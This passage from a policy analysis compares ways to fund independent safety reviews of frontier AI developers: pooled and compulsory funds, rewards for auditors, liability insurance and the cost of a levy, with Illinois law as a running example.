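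An independent nonprofit would hold the money and decide which assessors were qualified, based on their experience in attacking models to find weaknesses and the quality of their own security. It would also approve testing methods, choose an assessor for each company and pay for the work. After a set period, a different assessor would have to take over the company. Assessors could report interference through a protected channel, and companies that retaliated would face sanctions.

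The fund would take away developers' right to choose their reviewers, and it would not need a new law to do so. However, sanctions would probably not deter a company that could stop contributing, so members would need to commit several years of funding in advance.

The formula could also charge one developer far more than another that trained an equally powerful model, because it is based on capital spending, which usually means buying things such as buildings and computers. A developer that rents its computing power from a cloud company may have little capital spending of its own, while the cloud company has a great deal. Charging for total spending on computing, whether rented or bought, would be fairer, but the fund would need figures that companies prefer to keep private.

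Competition law is another obstacle. Rivals that buy a service together may be able to force down its price, and if they also agree on which suppliers are acceptable, they can shut one out. An evaluator that had published a damaging report might reasonably suspect that this had happened to it. Koivula and Tlaie think an independent nonprofit advised by both industry and civil society would help address antitrust concerns. It probably would, if developers could not veto an assessor or see what others were charging. A compulsory fund would raise less concern, because a law would create it rather than an agreement among competitors.

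Developers could also gain influence over the fund without breaking any law. The association that starts it represents them, and they would have a say in which assessors qualify and which methods are approved. For example, a rule that assessors must have worked with several leading developers would sound reasonable but exclude anyone the developers had refused to admit. The fund would still need the developers' consent for access.

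### A compulsory fund with a separate administrator

Kalkar and colleagues want a law requiring AI companies to pay, starting with the leading developers and later including businesses that use AI in their own products and services. Two of the paper's four authors work at Humane Intelligence, which evaluates AI systems, so organisations like theirs could gain work from the scheme. The paper's account of how such a fund would collect and spend money is nevertheless more detailed than Koivula and Tlaie's.

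Companies would pay an evaluation fee in advance, based on the expected work. The amount would depend on how many model families a company has, how much they have changed and how complex they are to assess. A fund administrator, with no companies or IVOs on its governing body, would collect the money. A public body would approve its budget and fees, much as the SEC does for the PCAOB, and an outside auditor would check its accounts every year.

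The administrator would divide the money among five accounts:

- ordinary reviews;
- a protected reserve for repeating reviews, retesting and responding to incidents;
- grants for shared testing methods, training and new reviewers;
- public reporting of combined findings;
- administration and oversight.

Written rules would determine when the reserve could be spent, and neither the companies nor the original reviewers could block its use. The reserve needs this protection because backchecks are easy to cut when money is short. Gujarat kept random assignment after its experiment but let the backchecks lapse. A separate account would make it visible if officials took the money for something else, though it would not guarantee that backchecks continued.

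IVOs would compete for work by submitting plans that describe what they intend to test, how, and what access they need. A committee whose members serve fixed terms would first reject any plan that was technically inadequate, insecure or understaffed, and only then compare prices. If several IVOs qualified, they could take turns or compete. A company could object to the chosen IVO because of a documented conflict of interest or a lack of skill, but could not pick a replacement. An arbitration authority would make the final decision in disputes over access.

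The administrator would pay in stages, for example when the IVO finished collecting data and when it delivered its final assessment. The administrator would check that qualified people had done the work and followed the approved plan, but would not need to see the findings. An IVO would earn nothing extra for a favourable result or for finding more failures.

Few existing bodies offer a close precedent. Kalkar and colleagues cite the PCAOB, but its levy pays for inspectors, while companies still hire their own auditors. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority is a better example of separating payment from selection. It can appoint a "skilled person" to review a financial firm at the firm's expense, though in other cases the firm makes the appointment. The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, is closer to a pooled fund. The US government and the motor industry fund it jointly,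 and committees independent of both judge its research.

Kalkar and colleagues also discuss the Oversight Board that reviews Meta's decisions about what users may post. Meta gave a trust $130 million, which it could not take back and which was meant to last six years. The trust, not Meta, employs the board's members, and separate trustees must agree before a member's contract ends early. But Meta still decides whether to add money when the trust runs low, so it controls renewal of the board as a whole, though not of individual members.

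The scheme's main weakness is its complexity. It needs a body to approve IVOs, an administrator, a selection committee, an arbitration authority and organisations to certify individual evaluators, most of which would be new. Kalkar and colleagues cite an average of about two months between new models at the leading developers. If bidding, objections and arbitration took six weeks, the review could begin just as the next model came out. Choosing IVOs a year ahead and assigning them to developers instead of particular models would avoid much of this delay.

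A fund that bought nearly all the reviews would also have great power over reviewers, because any reviewer it stopped hiring would have few other customers. With little competition for assignments, IVOs might do only what their plans required, a worry that critics also raised about assigning credit raters. Kalkar and colleagues propose to address this by basing future assignments partly on checks of past work. Those checks would need to give reviewers credit for noticing problems that their plans did not cover. Otherwise, the safest way for IVOs to get paid would be to write unambitious plans and follow them exactly.

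### Paying auditors for what they catch

Paying auditors for each problem they find, to encourage more effort, could backfire. *Both eyes open* (Bova, 2024) shows how, using a mathematical model of 50 auditors and 50 AI companies. In the model, an auditor first decides whether to invest in good testing tools. The companies see this choice before deciding how safely to behave, and some behave safely only if their auditor is good. The government wants good auditing but cannot tell directly which auditors provide it.

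Suppose an auditor with good tools spends 1 unit more than it earns from its clients, while a bad auditor breaks even. If the government pays only for violations caught, a good auditor that deters companies from violations finds nothing, earns no reward and loses 1 unit. It would do better to give up its tools. When enough auditors do so, companies can take risks again without anyone noticing.

Bova recommends that governments pay auditors by default and withhold the money only when evidence emerges that they missed something they should have caught. A short calculation, with symbols of its own, shows what this requires. Let the payment be g, and let m be the chance that the government discovers that a bad auditor missed a violation. The good auditor ends up with g − 1. The bad one ends up with g × (1 − m) on average. Investing in good tools is then worthwhile if

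g × m > 1

The government must discover more than half of the missed violations if the payment is 2, but only just over a tenth if it is 10. A higher payment can therefore make up for weaker monitoring, but no payment is high enough if the government never discovers a missed violation. For the same reason, a flat fee without any checks would not affect quality.

The results come from a model that leaves out real auditors' reputations and consciences. It also barely covers auditors who find a violation and keep quiet to please a client. Still, its recommendations fit the evidence from Gujarat, where the reform combined a decent fee with backchecks. The protected reserve in Kalkar and colleagues' scheme could pay for such checks. Bova also found that stronger auditing can slow companies unnecessarily when the risks are low, and that governments may not know how high the risks are until it is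 too late to change much.

### Compulsory insurance

The Institute for Law & AI proposes compulsory liability insurance for developers. If a model caused harm for which its developer was legally responsible, the insurer would have to pay at least part of the damages. Before setting a price, the insurer would want to know how likely such harm was, so it would test the model itself or hire someone to do so. The developer would ultimately pay for the review through its premium but would not be the reviewer's client.

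Suppose an insurance policy pays up to $1 billion, and the insurer estimates a 2% chance each year of a $1 billion claim (these figures are invented). The expected cost is $20 million a year. If a $1 million review finds a flaw and fixing it halves the risk, the insurer saves an average of $10 million a year, far more than the review costs. A lenient reviewer who missed the flaw would cost the insurer money. The insurer also has no reason to exaggerate the risk in its own calculations, because it could lose the customer to a competitor with a more accurate estimate.

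A much larger but less likely disaster would give the insurer less reason to pay for a review. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance each year of an accident that causes $200 billion in damage, and another $1 million review would lead to a fix that halves the risk.

| | Society | Insurer with a $1 billion limit |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if the accident happens | $200 billion | $1 billion |
| Average yearly loss before the fix | $200 million | $1 million |
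| Average yearly saving from the fix | $100 million | $0.5 million |
| Is a $1 million review worth buying? | Yes, many times over | No |

Illinois defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage in a single incident. A policy with a $1 billion limit would run out at about the point where property damage counts as catastrophic. A higher limit would help, but no private insurer could pay for a $200 billion loss on its own, and an insurer that would go bankrupt anyway has little reason to care how much larger the loss could be. A government could cover losses above the limit and require a minimum standard of review in return. It would then have much the same interest in the reviewer's honesty as an insurer, but it would also face the political pressures that affect government testers.

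Insurers may not want to cover AI developers. Brundage and colleagues urged governments to resolve insurers' requests to exclude AI risks from their policies. Insurers usually set prices from long records of past claims, and advanced AI has hardly any. If only two or three insurers were willing to cover the leading developers, weak competition might force a developer to accept a poor policy at a high price. A larger number of insurers might compete for these few, very large customers by requiring fewer tests. Losses from a bad decision might take years to appear, and by then the managers who won the customer could have collected their bonuses, as happened at the rating agencies.

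An insurer also has no obvious reason to publish what it learns, since a good risk assessment gives it an advantage over its competitors. The public could learn something from the premium, but not whether the danger is a biological weapon or many copyright claims. Insurance therefore seems better suited to common, moderately expensive harms than to the catastrophic risks that Illinois and the proposed federal law cover.

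### What a levy might cost

Suppose a law required five developers to have two reviews a year and assigned two independent teams to each review. If each team cost $1 million, the reviews would cost

5 developers × 2 reviews × 2 teams × $1 million = $20 million a year

or $4 million for each developer. A million dollars is a reasonable guess for a serious review. Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months, which adds up to two years of one person's work. At the roughly $460,000 per person per year that AVERI budgeted, this would come to $920,000, not counting the cost of running the models.

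Repeating a fifth of the 20 team reviews, as the researchers did with the pollution audits, would add $4 million. Allowing another 25% for administration and a reserve would bring the cost of a complete system to $30 million, or $6 million per developer.

The basic levy is small compared with what developers have promised or reformers have proposed. Five companies would contribute between about $50 million and $250 million a year to Koivula and Tlaie's proposed fund. Anthropic expects to invest an average of $200 million a year with Accenture, ten times the cost of reviewing all five developers. That investment isn't a budget for reviewing Claude, but the basic levy would match it only if each team cost $10 million.

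Reviewers would be harder to find than money. Only a few hundred people now do this kind of work, and the 20 team reviews would need about 40 of them full time, with another eight for the repeats. A levy that suddenly doubled the demand for reviews would mostly raise salaries until more people had trained. It might therefore make sense to start with one team per review and add the second after a year or two.

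The levy would also depend on very few payers. Five developers paying equally would each supply 20% of the money, well above the 10% or 15% limits commonly placed on fees from a single audit client. The table shows the share under other arrangements, all for a $20 million budget.

| Who pays | Share supplied by the largest developer |
|---|---|
| Five developers equally | 20% |
| Seven developers equally | 14% |
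| Five developers equally, with $5 million of public money | 15% |
| Five developers equally, with $10 million of public money | 10% |
| Five developers by revenue, one of which earns half the total | 50% |

Charging by revenue is usually fairer than charging everyone the same, but it makes the budget depend more on the largest payers. Public money reduces that dependence, though with five equal payers, taxes would have to cover half the budget to bring each payer's share down from 20% to 10%.

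However, limits of 10% or 15% exist because an audit client can take its fees elsewhere, as Washington Mutual could with its supervisor. A developer that supplies 20% of the funding but must pay regardless of what the reviewers find has much less bargaining power. The law would therefore need to make the levy impossible to withhold, for example by collecting it in advance and barring developers from releasing models until they have paid. A reserve of at least $4 million would let the reviews continue for a year if one of the five developers went bankrupt.

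Illinois already has most of this mechanism. From January 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate an advanced model in the state unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid a fee. The state agency can divide its costs proportionally among the large developers, according to Levi and colleagues. The fee currently covers only the administration of the Act, and each developer will hire its own auditor. Legislators could raise the fee to cover audits too and let the agency, or a body independent of it, choose the auditors. A developer could then avoid paying only by keeping its models out of Illinois, though it could still lobby the legislature to lower the fee.
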